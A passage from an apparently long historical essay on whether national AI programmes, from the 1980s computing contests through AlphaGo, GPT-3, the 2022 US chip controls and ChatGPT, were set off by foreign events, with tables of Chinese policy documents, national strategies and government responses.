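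There is a stronger case that Japan triggered Alvey, the British programme, and MCC, the American consortium. British officials, academics and businesspeople went to the Fifth Generation conference in Tokyo in October 1981, and Alvey grew out of the concern that followed. In the United States, Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote to the heads of computer companies because the Japanese plan worried him. Partly in response, one of them, William Norris of Control Data Corporation, called the meeting in early 1982 that led to MCC. The case is weaker for ESPRIT, because the European Commission had begun talks with Europe's largest electronics companies before MITI's announcement.

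Many more countries started crash programmes in response to Japan's plan than had done so after Sputnik. A paper written soon after Strategic Computing began, and published by the Nautilus Institute (2012), lists projects in Britain, France and West Germany and credits the Japanese with having "focused world attention" on advanced computers. Sweden founded a computer science institute in 1985, also in response to Japan's plan. Sweden was neutral and the European Community had no army, yet both wanted such programmes, which suggests that the worry they shared with Washington was about industry. The paper, written by an American, does report almost unanimous agreement that the United States had to keep its lead for national security, but that was an argument for staying ahead in general, and the country catching up, Japan, was an ally.

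The episode was therefore a national AI competition, not an arms race. Japan was building civilian computers. DARPA did want military AI for use against the Soviet Union, but no Soviet AI project plays a part in Roland and Shiman's account of how the programme began. In Richardson's terms, Washington had its own reasons to arm and was also reacting strongly to a trade rival, which is different from two armed forces building up AI against each other.

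### Why it stopped

In December 1984 a Pentagon advisory panel endorsed the American programme's military goals, but two panel members dissented. Robert Everett, who had worked on the first computerised air defence network, thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed faster computers. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work on IBM's most important computer of the 1960s, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. He recommended small, powerful computers, which the market was already improving.

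Brooks was largely right. DARPA never achieved the machine intelligence it had promised, although parts of the programme produced good results, especially in computers with many processors. Gwern, in *ARPA and SCI*, blames obstacles that the agency probably could not have overcome at the time, however well it spent the money. Kahn also failed to foresee how important personal computers would become. Companies competing to sell them eventually spent far more on research than DARPA's billion dollars.

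The same kind of competition hurt Japan's Fifth Generation project, which failed commercially. Fuchi's researchers built parallel machines for logic programming, but ordinary computers were improving quickly and already ran the software that customers wanted.

Politics also changed. In 1985 Congress passed a law to cut the federal deficit, which disrupted DARPA's programme and ended Reagan's defence build-up. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and by then Japan's long boom was over, so the two rivals Kahn had named in his drafts no longer did much to justify a budget request. DARPA's managers dropped the weaker parts of Strategic Computing and continued the stronger ones under a new name, "high performance computing". They now promised progress on a set of "grand challenges" instead of machines that could think.

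The American armed forces continued to use some AI. In 1991 they began using DART, a program that schedules the transport of troops and supplies. But DART was a planning tool, and its value did not depend on competition with another country. More than 20 years passed between the end of Strategic Computing and the Third Offset Strategy of November 2014, the Pentagon's next large effort to use AI against named rivals.

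A competition over AI can therefore start, stop and start again. The claim that governments began racing in the 2010s can only be about the present round, and even then it fits some countries better than others. Japan and the United States each ended the programme they had entered the 1980s contest with. China kept its 863 programme going until 2016, so its state support for advanced computing continued while the Americans and Japanese had lost interest in racing each other.

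## Did AlphaGo set off national AI plans?

The dates are more consistent with AlphaGo speeding up China's AI planning than starting it. Chinese officials had been including AI in their plans since 2015, and the State Council published its AI plan in July 2017, sixteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in Seoul. South Korea reacted to the match much faster than China did, while Canada and France wrote AI strategies for largely unrelated reasons.

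### Who called it a Sputnik moment

The trade site AI Business reprinted the *New York Times* story about the two unnamed professors as *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017). Both professors said that Lee Sedol's defeat had "a profound impact on politicians in China". They also described a Sputnik moment that opened the way for new research money, but that remark comes straight after a sentence about Ke Jie, so it isn't clear which match they meant.

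Their claim was more modest than later versions of it. They spoke of an impression on politicians and a flow of funds, and the story does not report them saying that China had no AI plans before the match. The reporter's own description of AlphaGo was that it was one of the greatest impetuses for the plan, which leaves room for others. Axios, in *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017), shortened this to a Go "debacle" that had led China to a Sputnik moment. In March 2018, Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford, published *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a long study of Chinese AI policy. Ding wrote that the match prompted "immediate reconsideration" of AI strategy among officials. The study cites the same *Times* story for this, but the story contains nothing about how quickly officials reconsidered their strategy.

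Kai-Fu Lee made the claim famous, but most of his evidence concerns industry. He describes founders who redirected, or merely renamed, their companies to benefit from interest in AI. He also writes that Chinese investors supplied 48% of the world's AI venture funding in 2017. This is good evidence of a start-up boom, but not of the Chinese government's motives.

The argument that AlphaGo influenced the Chinese government therefore depends heavily on the two professors. They may well have been right, since they had access that other commentators lacked. But they worked in a field that was about to receive a lot of money, and they were looking back on a match from the previous year.

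### What Chinese officials had already written

Ding argues that the State Council's plan formalised a priority that local governments and companies were already acting on. He lists the belief that the plan began China's AI planning as the first of four myths about Chinese AI policy. A month before the plan, the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry. Ding also finds much of the plan's method in a 2006 science plan, which set aside an estimated 500 billion yuan ($75 billion) for research and created sixteen "megaprojects", large research programmes that the central government chooses and pays for.

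The table puts the main Chinese documents in order, with the outside events that might have influenced them.

| Date | Event | What it meant for AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Made in China 2025, a plan for advanced manufacturing | Gives priority to "intelligent manufacturing", which relies partly on AI |
| 2015 | Internet Plus, a plan to spread internet technology through the economy | Names AI and asks for faster progress on its core technology |
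| March 2016 | *AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol* | |
| April 2016 | Robotics plan | Sets a target of 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020 |
| May 2016 | Three-year plan for Internet Plus and AI | First of these plans with AI in its title |
| July 2016 | List of 15 new megaprojects | No AI project |
| September 2016 | Expert committee meets on "AI 2.0" | Drafting of a strategy up to 2030 |
| October 2016 | *White House publishes its first AI reports* | |
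| Late 2016 | Plan for emerging industries | AI is sixth of 69 major tasks |
| February 2017 | AI 2.0 becomes the 16th megaproject | AI qualifies for substantial central funding |
| March 2017 | Premier's annual report to the legislature | Uses the term "artificial intelligence" for the first time |
| May 2017 | *AlphaGo beats Ke Jie* | |
| July 2017 | State Council's AI plan | AI has a national plan of its own |

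The two documents from 2015 show that AI was on the government's agenda before the match, though only as part of something else. Soon after the Seoul games, the Tsinghua University professor Deng Zhidong (2016) relied on both documents to argue for a national AI plan in *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* ("Suggestions for developing China's AI technology and industry"). He also mentioned that the heads of Baidu, China's largest search company, and iFlytek, a speech-recognition firm, had called for a national AI strategy at that year's "two sessions", the annual meetings of the legislature and its advisory body. Those meetings overlapped with the match, but Baidu's head, Robin Li, had already asked the 2015 session for a state-backed AI project, the "China Brain".

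Deng opens his article with AlphaGo's 4–1 victory and the public excitement about it. He ends by calling for Chinese versions of DARPA and Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bomb, and for the same determination with which China built its own nuclear weapons and first satellite. The match was what Kingdon calls a focusing event, because it gave Deng an occasion to ask for these things and a public that would listen.

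The three-year plan of May 2016 is harder to credit to the match, even though it appeared only two months later. Four government bodies jointly issued it, including the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry. It covered nine areas of technology and was meant to carry out Internet Plus. The four bodies could hardly have started from nothing in mid-March and agreed on all of this by May, but the excitement over Go may have helped them finish the plan or persuaded them to put AI in the title.

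### Missing in July, added in February

China's list of megaprojects from July 2016 is the strongest evidence that AlphaGo's victory in Seoul did not change Chinese policy overnight. It came out four months after the match, the same interval as between Sputnik and the Pentagon's founding of ARPA. China's science planners announced fifteen projects to run until 2030, on subjects such as quantum communication, cybersecurity and neuroscience, but none on AI. They had not overlooked the field, since they included big data and intelligent manufacturing with robotics, but evidently nobody with enough influence had insisted that AI needed its own project.

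One can also read the list as evidence that AlphaGo mattered. Around 2,000 officials, researchers and managers helped to draft the 2006 plan that created the previous megaprojects, and their disputes made it into *Nature*. If the new list took similar bargaining, it may have been nearly finished by March 2016, too late to add AI. It would then be surprising that officials reopened it after only seven months. The previous set of projects was ten years old, so AI might otherwise have been left off the list for a long time.

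The most conspicuous event of those seven months was the White House's publication of two reports on 12 October 2016, one on how the government should use and regulate AI and one on priorities for federally funded research. A third, on automation and jobs, followed in December. Ding notes that Chinese internet searches for "artificial intelligence" jumped when the first report came out, and that some analysts have found similarities between the American reports and the State Council's plan. Chinese officials added AI to the megaprojects four months after the October reports. Their earlier list, which left AI out, had come four months after AlphaGo's victory. On timing alone, the White House reports are more likely than AlphaGo to have changed the officials' minds.

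A 2016 notice on Fudan University's website, *Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group*, weakens that claim. According to the notice, the Chinese Academy of Engineering, a body of senior engineers that advises the government, held a founding meeting for its AI 2.0 expert committee on 1 September 2016, six weeks before the first White House reports. The science ministry had already asked the academy to draft a strategy to help China lead in AI by 2030, and the country's leadership had approved the idea. The White House had announced in May that it was studying AI, so Chinese officials could have known that something was coming, but they could not have copied the reports themselves.

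The notice also lists the subjects the committee discussed:

- learning from big data
- group or "swarm" intelligence
- reasoning across different media, such as text and images
- hybrids of human and machine intelligence
- unmanned systems that work by themselves.

The same five appear as the new focus of AI development on the first page of the State Council's notice issuing the 2017 plan, *国务院关于印发新一代人工智能发展规划的通知* (2017). The plan's technical core was thus in place almost nine months before AlphaGo played Ke Jie, so his defeat cannot have triggered the plan. The State Council dated the document 8 July, twelve days before releasing it and only 42 days after Ke's last game. A week after the match, *China's Go Masters and Researchers Are Optimistic about the Country's AI Future* in MIT Technology Review reported that China had added AI to its innovation strategy up to 2030 "earlier this year".

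The Seoul match's influence is harder to judge because it isn't clear when the academy began its work on AI 2.0. The committee met in September, but the academy must have given the subject some thought before the ministry commissioned a strategy from it. Synced (2020), an AI news site, describes a survey by Chinese AI researchers that dates the national plan 2015–2030, starting two years before the plan was published. The work may have started before AlphaGo, or the researchers may simply have preferred a round fifteen years. The match could at most have sped up a study that began in 2015, but it may have prompted one that began in the spring of 2016.

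Pan Yunhe, the academician most closely associated with AI 2.0, argued mainly that phones, sensors and the internet were producing so much data that AI had to change (Pan 2016, *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*). He expected China to need the new AI for crowded cities, factories and hospitals, and wrote that the academy had been studying smart cities, big data and intelligent manufacturing in recent years. He also used Japan's Fifth Generation project as a warning against putting hardware first. He mentioned that AlphaGo's victory had "attracted a new wave of global attention", but only after noting that large technology companies had bought about 140 AI start-ups since 2011 and that investment in the first half of 2016 had exceeded the total for 2015.

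Pan was promoting his own academy's programme, so it suited him to present it as the result of long study rather than a reaction to a board game. But he was also in a position to know, as the government made him head of the 27-member committee that advises on the plan in November 2017, according to *Profiles of Members of China’s New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

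### Central planning as usual?

Some China specialists saw the 2017 plan as mostly ordinary central planning that needed little special explanation. Rogier Creemers, who studies Chinese technology policy at Leiden, titled his section of *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) "Not a Moonshot, but a Legacy of Central Planning". According to Creemers, Chinese planners start from what the Party considers the basic problem of the age, then break it into smaller problems and write plans to solve them. At the time, the basic problem was the gap between what people needed and what the economy could produce. Planners have favoured science and technology among their solutions since Deng Xiaoping's time, and AI was the latest example. Creemers compares the plan to a list for Santa Claus, with some passages included only to soothe rival departments. Laskai, in *Beijing's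 AI Strategy*, also calls it old-school central planning, though with "a futuristic twist".

Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, writing in the same brief as Creemers, suggest that the science ministry wanted the plan because it was losing influence and could use AI to stay relevant. The plan puts a new AI office inside that ministry. Ding adds that the three-year plan of 2016 had divided responsibility among the science ministry and three other bodies, and that the State Council's plan mentions none of those three. One of them, the industry ministry, soon issued its own AI plan, and by the time the new office opened, fifteen government offices had a share in the work. Competition between ministries could explain much of the plan's timing, without any influence from Google or the White House.

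Elsa Kania, the brief's fourth author, puts more weight on foreign competition, and the plan's opening supports her. In it, the State Council calls AI a new focus of international competition and argues that the main developed countries already treat it as a major strategy for strengthening their competitiveness and protecting their security. The passage does not mention AlphaGo. A year later, the computer scientist Tan Tieniu described foreign strategies in nearly the same words in a lecture to leaders of China's legislature. Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, did cite AlphaGo, but as one achievement among several, alongside face recognition and skin cancer diagnosis. He dated the current AI boom from 2011.

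The best argument for AlphaGo's influence is that it raised AI's priority, and none of this rebuts that argument. Central planning explains why China produces plans, but not why AI rose so quickly among them. In the late-2016 plan for emerging industries, AI still ranked behind better radio and television networks. By the following summer, AI had its own national plan. The biggest jump in Chinese searches for "artificial intelligence" in 2016 came right after the Seoul match, and the jump in October was smaller. The PLA held a workshop on the match that April. In February 2017 the NDRC agreed to fund a Baidu-led deep-learning laboratory that, according to Quartz, was clearly modelled on DeepMind. Officials who had watched AlphaGo win would have needed less persuading to support it.

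AlphaGo probably sped up China's national AI plan by a few months, or possibly by years if AI would otherwise have had to wait for the next list of megaprojects. Even without AlphaGo, the ministries, the lobbying companies and the academy's earlier studies would very likely have led to some national AI plan.

The plan's best-known figures are targets for the AI industry's output, not commitments of government money: 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion (about $150 billion) in 2030. Most of this was expected to be sales by private companies. Ding compares the targets with a market researcher's estimate of 15 billion yuan for 2017, so the planners wanted the industry to grow tenfold in three years. MIT Technology Review reported that the government had pledged to invest about $15 billion in AI by 2018. That is close to 100 billion yuan, and the three-year plan of 2016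 had set a target on that scale for the size of the AI market, so somebody may have mistaken a sales target for a budget.

### South Korea took two days

On 17 March 2016, two days after AlphaGo's last game against Lee Sedol in Seoul, the South Korean government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won, about $860 million, on AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky in a strange way, because it had learned the importance of AI from the "AlphaGo shock" before it was too late.

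No other government attributed its AI plan to AlphaGo as clearly as South Korea's did, but two days is too short to design a five-year research programme, so some of the plan probably predated the match. South Korea had been funding Exobrain, an AI project meant to answer questions put in ordinary language, since 2013. The science ministry had also been preparing a joint research institute with large companies before the match, and brought the announcement forward. It is hard to tell how much of the trillion won was new money and how much the ministry had already intended to spend under other headings.

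The match sped up the creation of the institute, which opened that October with seven companies as shareholders, including Samsung and Hyundai. It may also explain the size of the fund, since a president who wanted to reassure a shaken public had good reason to name a large round number. Public shock led to an announcement within days, but it did not speed up a full national AI strategy, which South Korea published only in December 2019, almost four years after the match and well after countries where few people play Go.

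### The strategies of 2017 to 2019

At least 24 countries published a national AI strategy between 2017 and 2019. The table counts each country in the year of its first general strategy and leaves out regional bodies such as the European Union.

| Year | Countries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Canada, Japan, China, United Arab Emirates, Finland | 5 |
| 2018 | Mexico, France, United Kingdom, Sweden, India, Germany | 6 |
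| 2019 | United States, Denmark, Lithuania, Czech Republic, Luxembourg, Portugal, Estonia, Malta, Netherlands, Russia, Colombia, Singapore, South Korea | 13 |

Other lists differ because there is no agreed definition of a strategy. Researchers at the internet company Tencent and a Chinese government institute wrote in 2017 that China had followed the United States and Canada, so they must have counted the 2016 White House reports. The table dates the US strategy to February 2019, when President Trump signed an order on AI. Tan said in the 2018 lecture that Russia had a national strategy, although President Putin did not approve one until October 2019.

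Japan had the most in common with China and South Korea, as a neighbour with its own strong Go tradition. In April 2016, a month after the Seoul match, the government set up a council to write an AI strategy, which it finished in March 2017. But a national AI research centre had opened in Tokyo in May 2015, the science ministry had requested money for a second one that summer, and in January 2016 the cabinet had adopted a five-year science plan that included AI among its main technologies. The council's job was largely to coordinate ministries that were already spending money on AI. Its strategy concentrated on productivity, health care and transport.

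Canada published its strategy in the federal budget of March 2017, four months before China. It gave C$125 million to research institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto, through an organisation that had supported research on neural networks since 2004, when few others would. The government was worried about losing scientists trained in Canada to foreign companies, a concern that was older than AlphaGo and did not depend on it.

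In France, President Hollande's government began work on AI in January 2017. His successor, Emmanuel Macron, asked the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani for a new report that September. Macron announced €1.5 billion for AI in March 2018, two years after the Seoul match. By then Villani could point to several other countries' programmes, and he worried that France and Europe would come to depend on American and Chinese technology companies.

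The United States had less reason than any of them to see AlphaGo as a foreign success, since an American company owned it. The White House announced its study of AI only seven weeks after the match, but federal agencies had already spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the study dealt mostly with regulation, jobs and research. The resulting reports, published in the last months of the Obama administration, came with no new money. The next administration proposed cuts to several of the agencies that funded AI research.

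| Country | Before the Seoul match | Speed of response | Reasons given | Likely role of AlphaGo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | AI named in Internet Plus | Megaproject in 11 months, national plan in 16 | Foreign strategies, economic needs; two unnamed advisers cited AlphaGo | Accelerant |
| South Korea | Exobrain, institute in preparation | 2 days for the fund | The "AlphaGo shock" | Accelerant; perhaps trigger for the size of the fund |
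| Japan | Research centre, science plan | Council in 1 month, strategy in 12 | Productivity, health care, transport | Small accelerant at most |
| Canada | Long support for neural networks | 12 months | Keeping researchers | None visible |
| France | Public research in computing | 2 years | Dependence on foreign companies | None visible |
| United States | $1.1 billion a year in research | Study in 7 weeks, reports in 7 months | Regulation, jobs, research | None visible |

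Comparison between countries, the remaining trigger test, also counts against AlphaGo as the general cause. Finland, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates adopted the same kind of policy within a year of China, and few people there follow Go. All these governments could see that machine learning had begun to work. Deng gives the figures for a standard test in which a program gets five guesses at the object in each photograph, from a thousand possible kinds. The best older methods failed on 25.7% of the pictures. In 2012 a neural network cut that to 15.3%, and by February 2016, a month before the match in Seoul, Google had reached 3.08%. People fail on about 5.1%. Companies could sell products based on such results, so a finance minister could want a share of the business without understanding Go.

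Governments also had to worry about each other's strategies, which grew in number every year. The Tencent researchers had surveyed the field country by country, describing the United States as wanting to "defend the lead" and Britain as "unwilling to fall behind". Ding thinks that China paid particular attention to the United States, though he warns that foreign analysts may be assuming that Chinese officials share their view of events. One of the White House's 2016 reports had charted Chinese researchers overtaking Americans in the number of papers on deep learning. Allen and others then used China's 2017 plan to argue for a stronger American effort, and Trump's order of February 2019 was titled *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. By then at the latest, the two governments were competing over AI as a national industry, and each could cite the other's plans as a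 reason for its own.

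## Did GPT-3 or the image generators move governments?

Between GPT-3's appearance in May 2020 and ChatGPT's release in November 2022, laboratories and companies in several countries led projects to build large language models, and states supplied some of the money and computing. No government is known to have responded to GPT-3 with a national programme within days, as South Korea did after AlphaGo. The most important step any government took on AI in these years was probably the American restriction on selling advanced chips to China, in October 2022. American officials justified it by pointing to weapons and supercomputers.

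### The replies to GPT-3

Other developers set out to exceed GPT-3's 175 billion parameters. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) covers 26 Chinese models released between 2020 and 2022. The table lists some of the best known, with one South Korean and one international model for comparison.

| Model | Date | Parameters | Builders | Public support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
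| CPM | December 2020 | 2.6 billion | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), Tsinghua University | State-sponsored institute |
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | About 200 billion | Huawei, Recurrent AI, Peking University, Peng Cheng Lab | State-sponsored laboratory among the builders |
| Wu Dao 2.0 | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion (claimed) | BAAI with universities and Alibaba | State-sponsored institute |
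| HyperCLOVA | September 2021 | 82 billion | Naver, a South Korean internet company | None listed |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | 245 billion | Inspur, a Chinese server maker | None listed |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | 260 billion | Baidu, Peng Cheng Lab | Part of the computing |
| BLOOM | July 2022 | 176 billion | BigScience, an international group of researchers | Training on a French state supercomputer |

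Huawei and its partners presented PanGu-α eleven months after GPT-3. Their technical report, *PanGu-α* (2021), opens with GPT-3 as the example of what such models can do. They trained a model with more parameters than GPT-3 on 2,048 of Huawei's own chips. But they stopped training after 40 billion tokens (words or parts of words), compared with OpenAI's 300 billion, so they used only about a fifth as much computing power.

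Wu Dao 2.0 was even less comparable to GPT-3. BAAI said it had 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3, and English-language coverage called it the largest language model ever trained. According to Ding and Xiao, it was a series of separate models for text, images and other tasks, and no paper clearly describes a single system of that size. The standard version of its language model had 11 billion parameters.

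Some of the largest Chinese models used a design called mixture of experts, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few of them for each word, so a model can have a huge number of parameters and still need little computing to train. Alibaba's M6-10T, from October 2021, had 57 times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took less than 2% of the computing to train.

Yuan 1.0 was the first Chinese model to match GPT-3 in training compute, which is a better measure of effort than model size. Ding and Xiao count it among the models that appeared within a year of GPT-3, but their table dates it 17 months after.

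Ding and Xiao conclude that the Chinese government plays a much larger part in the country's AI research than Western governments do in theirs, often by paying for computing, though they give no figure for the public share. In South Korea, Naver seems to have built HyperCLOVA without state support. Its engineers' paper on the model, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021), acknowledges the company's own teams and its cloud business, but no public body.

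BLOOM had the clearest government support. Its documentation, reprinted in *Stronger Together* (2023), lists the French government as a funder, along with the AI company Hugging Face and the contributors' own organisations. The researchers trained the model on Jean Zay, a state supercomputer outside Paris, using computing time worth more than $3 million. In *BLOOM* (2022), they also thank Hugging Face for storage and for some of the computing behind the smaller versions. France had bought Jean Zay under the AI strategy that Macron announced in 2018, so the computer was running before GPT-3 existed. BigScience let people worldwide download the finished model, and a state seeking an advantage over its rivals would be unlikely to pay for that.

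### Laboratories ahead of ministries

It is harder to say who took the lead in China, because the laboratories there were partly the government's own. The science ministry and Beijing's city government and Party committee sponsor BAAI, a non-profit institute. Peng Cheng Lab, in Shenzhen, belongs to a provincial programme, and the Zhejiang provincial government founded Zhejiang Lab with a university and Alibaba. Chinese officials had traditionally funded research through grants from a national science foundation. These three laboratories instead pooled public money, professors and company engineers, which suits models too expensive for a single university.

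But all three opened between September 2017 and November 2018, at least a year and a half before GPT-3, in the same burst of state activity as the 2017 AI plan. After GPT-3 they had a specific kind of model to build, and BAAI and Tsinghua released their first attempt within seven months. Ding and Xiao read the developers' papers and interviewed researchers at leading Chinese laboratories, and they don't report that any ministry ordered a Chinese GPT-3. GPT-3 accelerated Chinese work on large language models as a whole, since Baidu and others were already building smaller ones. It may have triggered individual projects such as PanGu-α, which its developers patterned on GPT-3.

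The people who talked about GPT-3 in terms of national rivalry also worked in the laboratories. OpenAI did not offer its service in China, and in a 2021 video a BAAI expert warned that this could become a "technological blockade" if language models turned into a strategic resource. He compared training such models to "an arms race in AI" and said that BAAI had a duty to release Chinese ones. He was talking about models, not weapons, and his institute depended on the government's goodwill. Still, his remarks show that at least one state-backed laboratory saw GPT-3 as part of a national AI competition well before ChatGPT.

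An intelligence agency could have built a similar model in secret during these years, but there is no public sign that one did. The states that took part preferred to support teams that already had the skills.

### A footnote in Washington

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in a 2018 defence law, almost two years before GPT-3. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and its vice-chair was Robert Work, who had founded Project Maven at the Pentagon. Other members came from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. The commission published its final report in March 2021, ten months after OpenAI presented GPT-3, so the commission had time to take the new model into account.

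NSCAI's *Draft Final Report* (January 2021) briefly remarks that five years earlier few people would have predicted systems whose writing was almost indistinguishable from a human's, and cites OpenAI's paper in a footnote. The remark appears in a survey of the technology, as an example of how hard AI is to forecast, and the commission did not base its case for government action on it. Go appears more prominently, in the second paragraph of the introduction, which claims that a computer's victory at the game had "shocked other nations into action" but had not had the same effect on the United States. Allen had made the same argument in 2017.

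The commission's main concern was China. In the draft it called China an AI peer in some areas and ahead in some applications, and thought China could overtake the United States within ten years. Its evidence included the State Council's 2017 plan, the "national champion" companies China had chosen to lead AI development, and the PLA's work on "intelligentized" war, in which AI is as central as information technology is today. In the final report, as quoted by The Washington Times (2021), the commission told Americans that "we must win the AI competition" and asked Congress for billions of dollars. But Jodi Xu Klein reported in the South China Morning Post that the commissioners thought the United States could compete without ending joint research with China or all trade in technology.

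GPT-3 probably didn't shape any of this. The commission was already at work when the model appeared, and it could have written almost the same pages about China without it. The commission's advice on hardware mattered more for what came next. The draft recommended "targeted tools like export controls" to protect industries critical to national security, and NSCAI's *The Final Report* urged the country to stay at least two generations ahead of potential adversaries in microchips.

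### Text and pictures as a content problem

Other people in Washington did study GPT-3 closely, but they worried mainly about what it might write. *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (May 2021), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined whether such a system could produce material for disinformation campaigns, work that had previously required hundreds of people. This was a security question, since a hostile state might run the campaign, but it led people to think about defences against false news stories rather than plan a bigger American model.

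The image generators of 2022, above all Stable Diffusion, raised the same kind of worry. CSET pointed out that Stable Diffusion was open and small enough to run at home on fairly cheap equipment, so its makers could not control how people used it.

In September 2022 Anna Eshoo, who represented part of Silicon Valley in Congress, wrote about it to Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, and to the acting head of the White House science office. Vote Smart, which archives politicians' statements, dates her letter 20 September. *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022), a critical reply from the Foundation for American Innovation, dates it 22 September.

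Eshoo complained that people had used Stable Diffusion to make pictures of violently beaten Asian women and pornographic images of real people, and that they could easily remove its filter. She called the model dual-use, compared it to nuclear information, and asked the White House to consider export controls on unsafe models of this kind. She seems to have been concerned about misuse rather than a race between states. Her examples were about abuse, pornography and propaganda, and she did not argue that a foreign army would gain from the model or that the United States needed a better one. In a second letter on 18 October, which DataGuidance reported, she warned that AI could help someone make biological weapons.

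The Chinese authorities also treated AI-made pictures as content to regulate. In January 2022 the internet regulator published draft rules on "deep synthesis", its term for using AI to generate or alter text, images, sound and video. The final version, issued that November, required labels on synthetic material. The draft predates DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, so they cannot have prompted it. Face-swapping software, popular in China since 2019, is a more likely reason.

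Chinese laboratories also built image generators. BAAI, Tsinghua and Alibaba released CogView in May 2021, a few months after OpenAI showed the first DALL-E, and reported that CogView performed better. A Chinese version of Stable Diffusion followed within ten weeks of the original. As with the replies to GPT-3, engineers were copying and trying to beat foreign engineers, with some help from the state.

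### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, published its most sweeping rules yet on technology sales to China, restricting three kinds of trade.

- Advanced chips: companies now needed a licence to sell China the most powerful computing chips, or computers containing them. The rules also covered many chips that foreign factories made with American technology.
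- Supercomputers: sellers needed a licence for goods that they knew would go into a Chinese supercomputer.
- Chip-making: suppliers needed a licence to equip Chinese factories that made advanced processors or memory chips, and Americans needed one to help run them. If the factory was Chinese-owned, officials would normally refuse.

The restriction on chip-making supported the other two, because if Washington had blocked only chip sales, China could have bought chip-making machines and made its own chips.

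The official announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gives mostly military reasons. The bureau accuses China of using advanced chips to develop weapons of mass destruction and autonomous military systems, and to make its armed forces' planning, logistics and decisions faster and more accurate. It also cites surveillance and human rights abuses. One official mentioned China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, a goal from the State Council's 2017 plan. The law firm Thompson Hine noted in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022) that the bureau was also worried about "exascale" supercomputers, which do at least a billion billion calculations a second.

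ChatGPT cannot have caused these controls, because OpenAI released it 54 days later. The preparations had also begun before October. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, told Congress in July that he was reviewing its policy on China. In August the government ordered the chip designer Nvidia to stop selling China its A100 and H100, the main chips for training large AI models, without a licence. On 16 September Sullivan gave a speech that previewed the new approach, according to Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022). He said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed as large a lead as possible. The commission had recommended a lead of at least two generations only 18 months earlier.

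Washington had been restricting technology sales to Chinese buyers for years. In 2015, a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, it stopped Intel from supplying chips to Chinese supercomputing centres that it linked to nuclear weapons research. Later it restricted sales to particular companies, including Huawei. The October 2022 rules extended this approach from named buyers to the whole country.

GPT-3 is a more plausible influence than ChatGPT, since officials had more than two years to think about it. Jason Matheny, CSET's first director and a member of the commission, joined the White House to work on technology policy in March 2021, so at least one person near these decisions knew the subject well. The rules also targeted chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more, a speed that matters when thousands of chips work together on a large language model. But that speed also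 matters for simulating nuclear explosions, and the announcement mentions AI only in general, not language models. Without drafts or minutes from before July 2022, we can't tell how much GPT-3 influenced the rules.

Whatever the officials intended, the controls hit the Chinese laboratories trying to match GPT-3. Only three of the 26 models in Ding and Xiao's study came with an explicit statement that they were trained without Nvidia's chips.

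The controls were not a step in an arms race by Huntington's definition, because they added nothing to America's own forces. In Richardson's terms, Washington was trying to lower y, its rival's strength, rather than raise x, its own. But the controls are good evidence of military AI competition, since the United States changed its policy because of what it believed China's armed forces would do with AI, and said so in writing.

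## Did ChatGPT start a race between governments?

In the sixteen months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, at least seven governments announced new money for AI, a new public body or both. Much of the money was for large language models and the computers that train them. After AlphaGo, only South Korea had moved as fast and given the match as its reason, and no government had done the same after GPT-3.

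In *Winning the Defining Contest*, Williams (2025) describes ChatGPT and the previous month's American chip controls as two earthquakes that opened a new era of competition between the United States and China. He says strategists in Beijing, Washington and most other capitals have been preoccupied with using AI for national power since ChatGPT's release. Williams worked at an American nuclear weapons laboratory and wanted Washington to "run faster", so he had a reason to present the change as dramatic. But the list of government actions supports him quite well.

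| Government | Early official response | Early new money | New body or programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | City of Beijing promises to back rivals to ChatGPT, February 2023 | Over 40 million yuan ($5.6 million) in Beijing subsidies, July 2023 | Beijing's computing and data partnerships, spring 2023 |
| Britain | White paper on AI regulation discusses large models, March 2023 | £900 million for computing, March 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce, April 2023 |
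| United States | President discusses AI with his science advisers, April 2023 | $140 million for research institutes, May 2023 | AI Safety Institute, November 2023 |
| Japan | Prime minister meets Sam Altman, April 2023 | Up to ¥6.8 billion (about $48 million) for one cloud company, June 2023 | AI Strategy Council, May 2023 |
| France | Digital minister calls ChatGPT an "approximate parrot", February 2023 | €500 million for university AI centres, June 2023 | Committee on generative AI, September 2023 |
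| India | Ministry tells parliament it plans no AI law, April 2023 | ₹104 billion (about $1.25 billion) over five years, March 2024 | IndiaAI Mission, March 2024 |
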